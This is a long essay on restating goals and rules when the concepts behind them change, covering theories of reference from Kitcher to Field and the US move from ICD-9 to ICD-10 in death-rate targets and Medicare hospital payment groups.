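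Kitcher uses a "principle of humanity" to find out which event lies behind a particular use. The interpreter should assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires were connected to each other and to the world much as the interpreter's own are. In one of his examples, a millionaire named Eustacia Evergreen wants privacy, so she hires an impersonator, who moves into a neighbourhood under her name. A neighbour promises to take a friend to meet Eustacia Evergreen. Kitcher thinks the neighbour's main intention is to introduce the friend to a famous millionaire, so the promise refers to her, and a visit to the impersonator would not keep it. But when the same neighbour says that Eustacia invited him to a party, he is talking about the impersonator.

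Kitcher wrote in 1978 that he had found no convincing historical case that required Field's partial denotation. His account suggests going through an objective clause by clause and asking what prompted the use of the word in each place. In the regulations, "mass" means rest mass in a chapter about parking clamps and relativistic mass in a chapter about steering magnets. The same word may therefore need two translations, as "60-watt" did on the stairs and inside the lamp.

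This works badly when one clause draws on several events. Phlogiston theorists believed that breathing discharges phlogiston from the body into the air. A hospital order might therefore have read "fill the room with dephlogisticated air, so that the patients' lungs can discharge their phlogiston into it". The term "dephlogisticated air" here comes from both Priestley's gas and Stahl's theory, and the order's author would not have distinguished between the two.

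Stathis Psillos, a philosopher of science, objects that Kitcher's method divides Priestley's intention in two to make him sound more like a modern chemist. Priestley thought that the gas from the calx and the air without phlogiston were one thing, and he intended to refer to that thing. He would happily have said that dephlogisticated air exists and oxygen does not. On some of Kitcher's readings this statement contradicts itself, even though phlogiston theory was consistent. Psillos adds that the principle makes it too easy to find a referent for almost any abandoned term.

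For objectives, I would put the danger in terms of aims.

An interpreter who assumes the authors wanted what a sensible modern person would want in their place may replace their goal with a better one and call it a translation.

### Learning the old language

Kuhn thought Kitcher was answering the wrong question. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982) distinguishes translating an old theory from interpreting it. A translator replaces each sentence with an equivalent one in a language they already have, while an interpreter learns what the old words meant, which may require learning words that have no equivalent. Kuhn held that historians can and must interpret old theories, but that some essential terms in them cannot be translated. He called this lack of a common language *incommensurability*.

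A translator who follows Kitcher writes "oxygen" for some uses of "dephlogisticated air" and something else for others. Each choice may get the reference right, but a modern reader would find the translation a jumble. Priestley's readers saw the same term throughout, which was why one of his sentences seemed to them to support the next. Kuhn objected that Kitcher judges a translation only by whether it preserves reference, when a word's role in people's reasoning also matters.

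The problem usually affects groups of terms that people learn together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn later traced it to classifications that cut across each other, like the two ways of dividing cattle and buffalo meat.

The mass limit shows what can go wrong when someone translates only one term from such a group. Suppose engineers built a crash barrier for craft travelling at 0.6c. Using Newton's formula, they multiplied the 1,000-kilogram limit by the velocity and made the barrier strong enough for a momentum of 600 (in kilograms times the speed of light). Later, an official restates the limit as "a rest mass of at most 1,000 kilograms". The 900-kilogram craft complies, but its momentum is 1.25 × 900 × 0.6, or 675, and it breaks through the barrier. The limit had protected the barrier only in combination with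 the formula, so the two needed revising together.

Kuhn's view suggests that before restating an objective in new concepts, one should learn to use the old concepts, with all their connections, as their original users did. This is good advice for finding out what an objective was for. Someone fluent in phlogiston chemistry could explain why a metalworker wanted the phlogiston out. But fluency doesn't help where the old speakers had no settled practice. Nobody in Newton's day weighed things moving at 0.6c, so someone perfectly fluent in Newton's language would know everything Newton would have said about the craft and still be unable to choose between the two answers.

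### Pointing at a sample

The rival *causal theory of reference*, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, is meant to keep reference fixed when theories change. People attach a term to a sample, and the term then applies to whatever is of the same kind. Later speakers inherit the reference from earlier ones and can be wrong about almost everything else. According to Raatikainen, the theory appeals to philosophers of science because two theories can be compared if their terms refer to the same things, even if the meanings have changed. Many philosophers take the causal theory to rule out incommensurability, but McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, points out that Kuhn endorsed parts of it without giving up incommensurability.

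In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) argued for the theory with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth. The liquid in its lakes looks, tastes and behaves like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Putnam held that the English word "water" already referred only to H₂O, because that is what English speakers had pointed at.

His rule is to go back to the original samples, find out what they are, and apply the objective to everything of that kind. The rule works well in the sickroom example. Priestley's gas was oxygen, so the physician's instructions are about oxygen, whatever anyone believed about phlogiston.

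Putnam's reading does less well with a ship that has orders from 1750 to carry a hundred barrels of water. It implies that the crew disobeys if it fills the barrels on Twin Earth, even though XYZ, the liquid there, quenches thirst. Other philosophers read the old word more broadly. Eddy Zemach thought that in 1750 it covered both liquids and narrowed to H₂O only with modern chemistry. Hugh Mellor thought that both planets have water, and that not all water has the same structure. Either reading suits the orders better than Putnam's, because the crew would have obeyed them.

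Another difficulty is that a sample belongs to several kinds at once. A jar of Priestley's gas is a sample of oxygen, of gas, of things that make candles burn brightly, and of molecules with two oxygen atoms, and pointing at the jar doesn't show which of these kinds is meant. Ozone, which chemists identified only in the nineteenth century, also consists entirely of oxygen atoms, three to a molecule, but it damages the lungs. If "dephlogisticated air" named the element, the physician's instructions would permit filling the sickroom with ozone. The diamond maximizer faced the same choice when it had to decide whether carbon-14 was carbon.

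Michael Devitt repaired this by bringing in some of the speaker's beliefs. In his version, naming succeeds only if the thing present belongs to the general category the speaker has in mind. This explains why "Vulcan", which astronomers introduced for a supposed planet inside Mercury's orbit, refers to nothing. But a narrow category would exclude too much. William Herschel first reported Uranus as a comet, and nobody doubts which object he was reporting. Devitt therefore required only a very general category, and admitted that drawing its limits is partly arbitrary. A general category such as "gas" would not exclude ozone.

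Without some such condition, the theory also gives referents to terms that should have none. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, notes that the theory could make "phlogiston" refer to air without oxygen, since that was in the jar when the candle went out. An order to remove the phlogiston from a metal would then be an order to remove oxygen-free air from it. The theory also does not easily cover words such as "neutrino" and "quark", which physicists introduced before anyone had a sample to point at.

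### Whatever does the job

David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, from 1970, handles such words by defining them through a role. Take everything the theory says about a new term F, using other words that people already understand. Remove F and leave a gap, x. The result is a description T(x), and the definition is

F = the one thing x for which T(x) is true

Papineau illustrates this with atoms. They are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, each element has its own sort, and they combine in simple whole-number ratios. "Atom" refers to the one kind of thing that does all this, or to nothing if there is no such kind. The definition alone doesn't make the theory true, since experiments had to show that something fits it. Once scientists learn what fills the role, an identity follows from the definition, so Lewis did not need to assume bridge laws separately.

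Taken strictly, this would mean that terms from most superseded theories refer to nothing, because almost every such theory says something false about its subject. Lewis allowed that when nothing fits a term's description perfectly, the term can refer to the one thing that comes close enough. Oxygen matches most of what Priestley said about dephlogisticated air, so his term can refer to oxygen despite his mistake about phlogiston.

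Lewis's account does not include a threshold for how close a fit must be. Phlogiston was supposed to leave a metal when it burned and return when charcoal turned the calx back into metal. Electrons do something similar, since a burning metal gives them up to oxygen and regains them in smelting. But they stay in the calx, bound to the oxygen, whereas phlogiston was supposed to spread through the air and make it unfit to breathe. Someone who cared about the metal might accept electrons as a near fit, while someone who cared about the air would not.

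It also leaves open which of a theory's statements belong to the definition. Papineau argues that this is often harmless. He sorts the statements into those that certainly belong, those that certainly don't, and those that might. If a single thing fits the statements that certainly belong, and it also fits those that might, the term refers to it whichever of the doubtful statements are included. For example, it makes no difference whether "atoms have nuclei" is part of the definition of "atom", because the same things fit either way.

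The same test shows a problem with "mass". Suppose the only certain statement is that bodies with more mass are harder to accelerate. Rest mass and relativistic mass both fit. If we add Newton's formula for momentum, only relativistic mass fits. If we instead add the constancy of mass, only rest mass fits, and if we add both, neither does. For terms like this, Papineau recommends tightening the definition.

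Someone carrying an objective over could apply Lewis's idea by looking for whatever now fills the old term's role. It seems best to give the most weight to the parts of the role on which the objective depended. For the sickroom, supporting breathing matters and the story about phlogiston doesn't. For the magnets, the link to momentum matters more than constancy. This approach handles purposes better than the causal theory does, but it works only if someone knows the purpose. Lewis's definitions also describe the term's role in a theory, which may be quite different from its role in a regulation.

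If the authors are still alive, we can find out which statements they treat as essential by asking, as Papineau suggests, what they would say if nothing fitted a statement about F. The statement was part of the definition if they would say that there was no such thing as F, but not if they would say that they had been wrong about F. We could ask the same question of people who are writing a target or a limit today. Would they drop the limit if mass turned out to vary with speed, or would they want to know which mass matters for the magnets?

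### Translations that fit equally well

All these accounts, apart from Field's in some cases, assume there is usually a right answer about what a term referred to. W. V. O. Quine challenges this assumption in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit", but also as "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing at a rabbit points at all of these. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help, because the linguist has to translate "same" too. Quine argued that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

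Suppose a village pays hunters one coin for each gavagai. An official who translates this as "one coin for each undetached rabbit part" will pay many coins for a single rabbit. Quine would reply that the official has mixed two translation manuals. A manual that translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" must also change how it translates "each" and "one", so that a whole rabbit still earns one coin. His account therefore suggests adopting any complete manual that fits the speakers' practice and applying it to every word, without worrying about which manual is right.

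That is sensible as long as the manuals lead to the same action, but they can differ on cases for which the speakers had no settled response. One manual can translate Newton's "mass" as rest mass throughout and another as relativistic mass. With adjustments to the surrounding words, both can fit everything that Newton's contemporaries ever weighed, but they give different results for the craft at 0.6c. If either manual is acceptable, whoever picks one is setting the limit.

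*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* takes a cleaner example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. An isolated community invents complex numbers and writes "/" and "\" for the two square roots of −1, which mathematicians elsewhere write as i and −i. Exchanging i and −i throughout any purely mathematical sentence doesn't change whether it is true, so nothing in the community's mathematics could favour translating "/" as i rather than −i. The choice also has no consequences, whereas the robot with the unlabelled tanks, which faced the same symmetry between medicine and water, would have poured the medicine away if it had chosen wrongly.

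The philosopher Steve Leeds accepts that older terms can be indeterminate, but denies that it makes sense to say this of our own. Field suspects Leeds reasons that reference in our own language comes down to statements such as "'mass' refers to mass", which leave no room for indeterminacy. Field replies that "refers" may be indeterminate too. Whichever quantity we assign to "mass", we assign the matching relation to "refers", so the statement is always true and does not make "mass" any more determinate.

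History supports Field's view here. Before Newton, people called one thing "heavier" than another without distinguishing weight from mass. A 30-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a 10-kilogram rock on Earth but weighs only about half as much, so an old instruction to "choose the heavier rock" doesn't settle which one to choose. Newton's distinction resolved that case, and Einstein then found a further distinction within "mass".

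Field also gives a current example, the Ricci tensor, which describes part of the curvature of spacetime in Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists generally believe that this term makes no sense at very small scales and that a quantum theory of gravity will replace it, but they don't yet know with what. A limit on this curvature would have a clear meaning near a star but might have none at the smallest scales. We could not yet apply Field's rule there, because nobody can list the candidates.

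## National death-rate targets after the causes of death were recoded

Health officials who replace a classification of diseases can apply both the old version and the new one to the same deaths. The United States did this when it moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). It classified deaths under ICD-10 from January 1999, but Healthy People 2010, the national health targets that the government published in 2000, took most of its starting death rates from years when ICD-9 was still in use.

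One of the targets was to cut the cancer death rate by 21 percent, from 202.4 deaths per 100,000 people in 1998 to 159.9 in 2010. These rates are age-adjusted to a fixed mix of ages, so an ageing population alone doesn't raise them. All later measurements of progress would use ICD-10.

### One cause for each death

The cancer death rate counts people whose *underlying cause* of death was cancer. The underlying cause is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death, and each death has only one.

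An American death certificate has two parts for medical causes. In Part I, the doctor lists the chain of conditions, from the one closest to death down to the one that began it. Part II is for other conditions that contributed. If the doctor writes "pneumonia" on the top line and "stroke" on the line below, the coder normally chooses stroke. The coder generally accepts the condition on the lowest line used, unless it is very unlikely to have caused everything above it.

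Doctors often fill in death certificates badly. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) mentions chains of causes written in reverse order and certificates that name cardiac arrest as the cause, which explains very little. The ICD therefore includes further rules for choosing another condition from the certificate, to find the cause that is most informative for public health. In the United States, software applies most of these rules, using tables of which conditions can cause which.

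### New categories and new rules

The World Health Organization revises the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to keep up with changes in medicine. ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories for causes of death, compared with about 5,000 in ICD-9. Heart attacks had one code in ICD-9 and have six in ICD-10, depending on the site. Other conditions moved between categories. For example, end-stage kidney disease was in a residual category in ICD-9 but is grouped with kidney failure in ICD-10.

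The selection rules also changed, partly because they depend on beliefs about which conditions can cause others. Under ICD-9, if a doctor wrote that HIV had led to a cancer, coders usually treated this as highly improbable and recorded a cancer death. Under ICD-10, coders accept that HIV can lead to any cancer, so they count the same certificate as an HIV death.

The rule change with the largest effect concerned pneumonia, which often kills people already weakened by something else. Under both revisions, coders do not record pneumonia as the underlying cause of death if it is obviously a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate, but ICD-10 applies this rule to many more conditions. Suppose a woman dies of pneumonia two months after a car crash, and her doctor enters the pneumonia in Part I and the crash in Part II. Coders using ICD-9 would attribute her death to pneumonia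 because the crash happened more than four weeks before she died, while those using ICD-10 would attribute it to the crash.

About 30 percent fewer deaths are assigned to pneumonia under the new codes, because coders follow different instructions for assigning them. A crosswalk does not show this drop, because it only matches the old pneumonia codes, 480 to 486, with the new ones, J12 to J18.

### Coding 1.85 million deaths twice

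To measure the combined effect of the new categories and rules, Anderson and colleagues took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. They then calculated a *comparability ratio* for each cause:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

Anderson and colleagues' sample contained 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80 percent. It wasn't random, because the software had rejected about a fifth of all records and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time. The researchers left out causes that the sample clearly represented badly, and argued that the missing records would make little difference to most of the others. The final ratios, which appear on the *Comparability ratio* page of CDC, the US public health agency (last updated in September 2026), support that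 argument.

| Cause of death | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | 0.6974 |
| Lung cancer | 0.9837 | 0.9844 |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | 0.9852 |
| All cancers | 1.0068 | 1.0093 |
| Stroke and related diseases | 1.0588 | 1.0502 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | 1.5812 |

Influenza and pneumonia has the lowest ratio on CDC's current list and Alzheimer's disease the highest. Some narrower categories changed far more. Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives preliminary ratios of 0.39 for unspecified and chronic bronchitis and 14.13 for "other land transport accidents". The second ratio is so high because ICD-10 coders could no longer assume that a vehicle in a road accident was a motor vehicle unless the death certificate said so. American officials decided to keep making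 that assumption for accidents on roads and highways, which moved the ratio for motor vehicle deaths from 0.8527 to 0.9754. This local agreement kept the old category nearly intact, much as the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's extra codes for okra did.

The ratio measures only the net effect of recoding, so it can be near 1 even when deaths have moved into and out of a category. Cancer, for example, gained deaths that ICD-9 coders had assigned to pneumonia and lost some to HIV and to tumours of uncertain behaviour.

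Ignoring the ratio would have been a serious mistake for pneumonia. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia apparently fell by 30.7 percent in a single year, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, 0.6982, gives 64,144, so the comparable fall was 0.7 percent. If the government had promised to cut the age-adjusted rate by 20 percent from its 1998 level of 34.6 per 100,000, the 1999 rate of 23.5 would have met the target with almost no lives saved.

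### A ratio can go out of date

Deaths attributed to Alzheimer's disease rose so sharply because ICD-10 merged presenile dementia into that category. Under ICD-9, a death certificate that said "Alzheimer's-type dementia" counted as presenile dementia, because Alzheimer's disease required a definite diagnosis. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's is enough.

Anderson and colleagues warned that their ratio was already too low. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded as Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725, while those coded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672. Calculated from 1998 deaths, the ratio would have been at least 1.69, and they thought it could reach 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Any fixed weight for a merged category becomes inaccurate when the mix of causes within it changes. Nobody was exploiting that weakness here; the mix changed because doctors had become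 more likely to write "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on certificates.

In Wisconsin, the ratio worked well for septicaemia, or blood poisoning, but badly for Alzheimer's disease. The state recorded 317 deaths from septicaemia in 1998, which the ratio converts to 379, and it recorded 376 in 1999. It recorded 513 deaths from Alzheimer's disease in 1998, which the ratio converts to 797, but it recorded 1,169 in 1999. Some of that gap may be a real increase, but the ratio can't be used to tell how much.

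### Two ways to restate the cancer target

Healthy People 2010 originally planned to keep the ICD-9 baselines and publish information about comparability alongside the later figures. Officials then changed their minds. According to Healthy People 2010's *Technical Appendix*, they moved the baselines for most specific causes of death to 1999, the first year of ICD-10. (Hospitals went on using a version of ICD-9 for diagnoses, so targets based on hospital records did not need this change.)

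For cancer, the baseline became 200.8. Officials then scaled the target in proportion:

159.9 × 200.8 / 202.4 = 158.6

The new target was still 21 percent below the baseline. CDC's *Healthy People 2010 Operational Definition* for the cancer target attributes the lower baseline to changes in the ICD. That can't be right, because the comparability ratio for cancer is above 1. On its own, the recoding would have raised the 1998 rate:

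202.4 × 1.0093 = 204.3

The published fall of 1.6 therefore combines a rise of about 1.9 from the new codes with a fall of about 3.5 in cancer mortality. Both baselines use the population of 2000 as the standard, so a change in age adjustment can't explain the published fall.

Officials could instead have kept 1998 as the starting year and applied the ratio to the target as well:

159.9 × 1.0093 = 161.4

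The preliminary ratio, available from 2001, would have given a target of 161.0. Either way, the target would have gone up, but the official revision lowered it.

Healthy People measures progress as the share of the planned reduction that the country has achieved so far. The cancer death rate in 2003 was 190.1, which leads to three different verdicts:

| Method | Baseline | Target | Progress by 2003 |
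|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old numbers alone | 202.4 | 159.9 | 29% |
| Start again from 1999 (official) | 200.8 | 158.6 | 25% |
| Apply the comparability ratio | 204.3 | 161.4 | 33% |

The official method gives the lowest figure because it ignores the improvement between 1998 and 1999.

Recoding affected individual cancers differently. In the Department of Health and Human Services' *Cancer*, a list of revised objectives, the lung cancer baseline falls from 57.6 to 55.5. New rules made coders more likely to treat a lung tumour as having spread from elsewhere, which lowered the rate by about 0.9. The remaining 1.2 was a real fall in mortality.

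### Percentage, level or ambition

The official revision kept the percentage exactly but changed the level. The revised target of 158.6 under ICD-10 corresponds to about 157.1 under ICD-9, lower than the 159.9 the government first announced. That original target corresponds to about 161.4 under ICD-10, and the difference between 161.4 and 158.6 is equivalent to about 7,600 deaths a year in a population like that of 2000.

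The target also became slightly more ambitious. With the 1998 rate converted to ICD-10 terms, reaching 158.6 requires a 22.4 percent reduction from that year instead of 21 percent. The average annual reduction needed rises from 1.9 percent starting in 1998 to 2.1 percent starting in 1999. If cancer mortality had risen by 3.5 between those years, the same method would have produced a baseline of 207.8 and a target of 164.2. Moving the baseline thus makes a target stricter when mortality has fallen and looser when it has risen, which is the opposite of what someone holding a government to its promises would want.

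There were still good reasons to use a 1999 baseline. CDC wanted a single classification to cover the whole decade, so that the trend would be consistent. Healthy People 2010 also aimed to eliminate differences in health between groups, which meant tracking death rates by race, sex and education. CDC warns that the national ratios may not suit particular groups, because the mix of causes of death differs between groups. A 1999 baseline requires no ratio, either for the nation or for any group. Officials could have used the ratio for the national target and 1999 baselines for the groups, but they would then have had two sets of numbers to explain.

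A higher number after recoding doesn't necessarily mean a weaker target. CDC gives the revised stroke target as 50 deaths per 100,000, which is equivalent to about 48 under the old ICD-9 codes. Someone who compared the 50 with an ICD-9 target of 48 might think the government had relaxed the target.

Keeping the same percentage reduction isn't always right either. For cervical cancer, the baseline fell from 3.0 to 2.8 but the target stayed at 2.0, so the required reduction shrank from 33 percent to 29 percent. Officials had set this target by a method they called "better than the best", aiming to improve on the rate of the racial or ethnic group that was already doing best, so the national percentage was only a by-product. Preserving that aim would require recalculating the best group's rate under ICD-10 and setting the target below it. Because the figures are rounded to one decimal place,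 however, this case supports only tentative conclusions.

For cancer, the recoded rates probably still measure what officials cared about. If a patient weakened by cancer dies of pneumonia, better cancer treatment might have saved them, so it makes sense to count the death as a cancer death. But someone who wants to know whether a pneumonia vaccine is saving lives might prefer the old rules. If the vaccine protects a stroke patient from fatal pneumonia, ICD-10 statistics may show the benefit as one fewer stroke death.

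One remedy is to count every death certificate that mentions a condition, whether or not it was the underlying cause. According to Healthy People 2010, several of its objectives did this. A new rule for choosing the underlying cause doesn't affect these counts, although changes in the categories still do. But one death can count towards several targets, so the figures for different causes no longer add up to total deaths.

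### Targets for 2020 and the move to ICD-11

The 2020 targets used baselines from years when ICD-10 was already in use, so they needed no conversion. For coronary heart disease, Healthy People 2020's *Summary of Objectives* gives a baseline of 126.0 in 2007 and a target of 100.8, a reduction of 20 percent. The new cancer target was 161.4, which happens to be the figure that the comparability ratio would have given for 2010. It was looser than the official 2010 target. Targeted Oncology's *Healthy People 2020 Initiative Demonstrates Progress on the Status of Cancer* reports that the country met it.

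The United States plans to move its death statistics to ICD-11. Robert Anderson, who led the 2001 study, set out a timetable in a July 2023 presentation, *Implementation of ICD-11 for mortality*. The coding software and its tables of causes have to come first, because the software codes about 85 percent of records without human help. A new double-coding study would follow in 2026–27, and the switch would not happen before January 2028 even if all went well. The previous switch took seven years. RACmonitor's *ICD-11 in 2025* still described the country as in an exploratory phase.

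A switch in 2028 or 2029 would be awkward for any death-rate target with a 2030 deadline. Officials could move the cancer baseline to 1999 because they still had eleven years to achieve the full 21 percent reduction. Asking for the same reduction between 2028 and 2030 would make no sense. Officials would instead have to restate the original target using a comparability ratio, which they would need before the deadline.

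## Hospital payment rules and quality measures under new diagnosis codes

American hospitals kept using a version of ICD-9 for more than sixteen years after death statistics moved to ICD-10. They switched to ICD-10 on 1 October 2015, after the government had postponed the date twice. The change increased the number of diagnosis and procedure codes from about 18,000 to about 140,000.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses these codes to sort hospital stays into payment groups, formally called Medicare Severity-Diagnosis Related Groups. The main diagnosis and any surgery determine the general type of group. Certain secondary diagnoses count as complications and can move the stay into a higher-paying group of the same type. Each group has a weight, and the payment is roughly proportional to it.

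These rules consisted of lists of old codes, so a claim in new codes would have matched none of them. *Converting MS-DRGs 26.0 to ICD-10-CM and ICD-10-PCS*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes two solutions. A payer can rewrite the objective by replacing the lists with lists of new codes, or translate back by converting each incoming claim into old codes and applying the old rules. Researchers tried both on the same records.

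### A dictionary whose two halves disagree

Both methods need a crosswalk. CMS and CDC published one called the General Equivalence Mappings, which has two sets of tables. One set lists the possible new codes for each old code, and the other lists the possible old codes for each new code. Reversing the first set does not produce the second.

The old code 250.40 meant type 2 diabetes (or diabetes of unspecified type) with kidney complications. The old-to-new table lists three translations: E11.21, for diabetic nephropathy, a form of kidney damage; E11.22, for diabetic chronic kidney disease; and E11.29, for other diabetic kidney complications. In the new-to-old table, only E11.29 translates to 250.40 alone. E11.21 and E11.22 each require a second old code as well, because 250.40 doesn't specify the kidney disease.

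The tables differ because each is meant to express the full meaning of the code the user starts from. Code 250.40 indicates only that the kidneys are affected, so any of the three new codes could apply. E11.21 is more specific, so converting it to 250.40 loses detail.

Many new injury codes specify the left or right side of the body, which the old ones did not. The old-to-new table therefore translates an old injury code to the new code for "unspecified side". A payment list compiled from that table would miss patients whose codes specified a side. CMS instead used the new-to-old table in reverse, collecting every new code that translates back to each old one. This method replaced four old codes for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, with 28 new ones.

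The official user's guide, *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (National Center for Health Statistics, 2018), warns that the mappings "are not crosswalks" in the sense of simple translations that work the same in both directions. Most entries are flagged as approximate translations. Other flags mark codes that can be translated only by a combination of codes, and codes that have no translation.

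Some old and new codes classify the same condition by different facts. For spotting during pregnancy, the old codes recorded whether the patient gave birth during that hospital visit, while the new ones record the trimester, and neither fact determines the other. When an old code and a new code are each more specific in a different way, the tables give only the closest match, according to HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*.

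### Rewriting the payment groups

CMS wanted each stay to fall into the same group as it would have under the old codes. As a rule, it replaced each list of old codes with a list of new ones and left the logic connecting the lists unchanged. There were about 500 lists, and the project took about 18 months.

CMS tested the method on diseases of the digestive system. Automatic replacement was enough for 95 percent of the codes, and the team changed the rest after clinical review. One old procedure code, for implanting a radioactive element anywhere in the body, had 261 new counterparts, including codes for implants in the eye and the foot. The team kept only the 21 digestive system codes on the digestive list and assigned others to the lists for the relevant parts of the body.

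Merges were harder. The new code K22.8, "other specified diseases of esophagus", also covers bleeding from the oesophagus, which used to have its own code in a different payment group. Each main diagnosis must be on exactly one of the payment program's lists, so the team had to choose one for K22.8. Medicare's records for 2007 contained 10,167 cases of bleeding and 8,685 of the miscellaneous diseases.

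The team followed the more common old code when it clearly dominated, and otherwise the closest description. It used the description for K22.8 and put the code with the miscellaneous diseases. If the mix of patients stayed the same, this would move 54 percent of them to a different group, compared with 46 percent if the team had chosen the bleeding group. The difference is small, and nobody knew what the future mix would be, but an agency whose only aim was to move as few patients as possible would have chosen the bleeding group.

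In a few places the logic also had to change. Closing a surgical opening in the small intestine used to have one code and now takes two. When either new code appears alone, it replaces the old code for a different procedure, and the three procedures belong to three payment groups. The team therefore had to make the program look for the pair.

### Eleven million stays, grouped three times

Mills, Butler and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare Inpatient Hospital Payments*, compared the two methods on nearly 11 million Medicare stays from 2009, worth about $119 billion in payments. No large database in the new codes existed yet, so they used the General Equivalence Mappings to turn each old record into a plausible new one. They then grouped every stay three times:

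- the original record under the original rules
- the new record under CMS's rewritten rules
- the new record, translated back into old codes, under the original rules

For the translation back they used CMS's Reimbursement Map, a simplified version of the new-to-old tables that gives each new code a single translation.

| Compared with the original grouping | Rules rewritten | Records translated back |
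|---|---|---|
| Patients in a different group | 1.68% (about 184,000) | 3.66% (about 400,000) |
| Change in total payments | +0.05% (about $60 million) | −0.34% (about $400 million) |
| Range across types of hospital | −0.01% to +0.18% | −0.46% to −0.14% |

Rewriting moved fewer than half as many patients as translating back did, and the gains and losses in payments nearly cancelled out. Translating back reduced payments to every type of hospital that Mills and colleagues examined. That 0.34 percent reduction would have cost hospitals hundreds of millions of dollars a year for no medical reason.

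Like the comparability ratio for cancer deaths, the total for the rewritten rules does not show individual changes. Mills, Butler and colleagues' later update, *Estimating the Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare Inpatient Hospital*, applied a newer version of the rewritten rules to another 10.8 million stays. About 1 percent of patients changed group. Moves to better-paid groups added 0.10 percent to payments and moves to worse-paid groups removed 0.14 percent, for a net loss of 0.04 percent. A hospital that treated many patients of the types whose payments fell would have lost more than 0.04 percent.

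### One choice for every rule

Mills and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of choices each method allows. When a new code could stand for either of two old ones, a map applies the same choice to every rule that uses the code, while people rewriting the rules can choose separately for each rule.

Suppose a new code X covers two old codes, A and B, which were paid differently under the old rules. Among patients admitted because of X, 90 percent would have had code A. Among patients admitted for something else who also have X, 80 percent would have had code B.

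| | Misplaced when X is the main diagnosis | Misplaced when X is a complication |
|---|---|---|
| Map X to A | 10% | 80% |
| Map X to B | 90% | 20% |
| Rewrite each rule separately | 10% | 20% |

A payer can install the map without reopening hundreds of lists. But a careful rewriting of the rules never has to do worse than the map, because whoever rewrites them can copy the map's choices. De Blanc's map between two models of a corridor has the same limitation, since it uses the same translation for every goal the robot might have.

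Mills and colleagues also tried the Reimbursement Map on a second grouping system, All Patient Refined DRGs, which many state programmes and private insurers used. Translating back moved 4.90 percent of patients to a different group. They attribute the higher figure to the map, which CMS had made for Medicare's groups. That is plausible, but the second system also divides patients more finely, into four levels of severity, which gives each patient more chances to change groups. Mills and colleagues did not test a map made for this system or a rewritten version of the system, so their figures can't separate the two explanations.

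The right translation between old and new diagnosis codes can depend on what the translation is for. The old codes for complications of pregnancy recorded whether the patient gave birth during the visit, but the new ones don't. Most patients with these codes in hospital wards have given birth, while most in outpatient clinics have not. According to CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS to ICD-9-CM Reimbursement Mappings* (2016), the map follows the hospital pattern and chooses the old codes for patients who gave birth. A clinic that used it would record births that had not happened.

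By 2016, CMS was also using the rewritten rules to improve the map. If a new code had several possible old translations, CMS first looked for one that the old rules treated exactly as the rewritten rules treated the new code. This settled 6,216 of the ambiguous diagnosis codes and left 206 for CMS to settle by frequency. The method should bring the results of translating codes back closer to those of rewriting the rules, but it requires rules that have already been rewritten.

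### How far to trust the comparison

The 2011 study generated its new records from the same mappings that CMS had used to rewrite the rules, so some mapping errors would have cancelled out. If a mapping wrongly linked an old code to a new one, the simulated patient would have received the wrong new code, and the rewritten rule would have accepted it. Real coders work from the patient's chart and might have chosen a different code. For example, the simulation converted 250.40 to E11.29 unless something else in the record indicated a more specific code, but a coder who saw "nephropathy" in the chart would have written E11.21.

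About 19 percent of the code translations also required a random choice, usually because the old record lacked a detail such as left or right. Mills and colleagues argue that these choices could not affect the payment group, because the rewritten rules ignored every distinction missing from the old codes. This seems right, but it also means the records could not be used to test rules that relied on the new detail.

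The later update shows how much the results depend on the simulation. It recreated the new records with progressively cruder methods. The share of patients who changed group rose from 1 percent to 3.1 percent when the method no longer converted combinations of old codes into a single new code. It reached 4.5 percent when each old code had to become exactly one new code. That range is wider than the gap the 2011 comparison found between rewriting and translating back. The 2011 comparison is still informative because both methods started from the same simulated records, but neither of its percentages is a reliable forecast by itself.

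The study also assumed that hospitals would not change how they code. But a hospital that loses money because a vague diagnosis no longer counts as a complication has a reason to ask its doctors for a more specific one.

All the authors worked for 3M Health Information Systems, which sold software for coding and grouping hospital records. They concluded that payers should rewrite their systems instead of relying on maps. That conclusion probably served 3M's commercial interests, but their explanation doesn't depend on trusting them, because the argument about one choice for every rule holds for any map.

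### Distinctions that disappeared

If the new codes had only added detail, the rewritten rules could have ignored it and reproduced the old rules perfectly. Most of the remaining changes of group came from places where the new codes are less detailed than the old ones or follow different rules.

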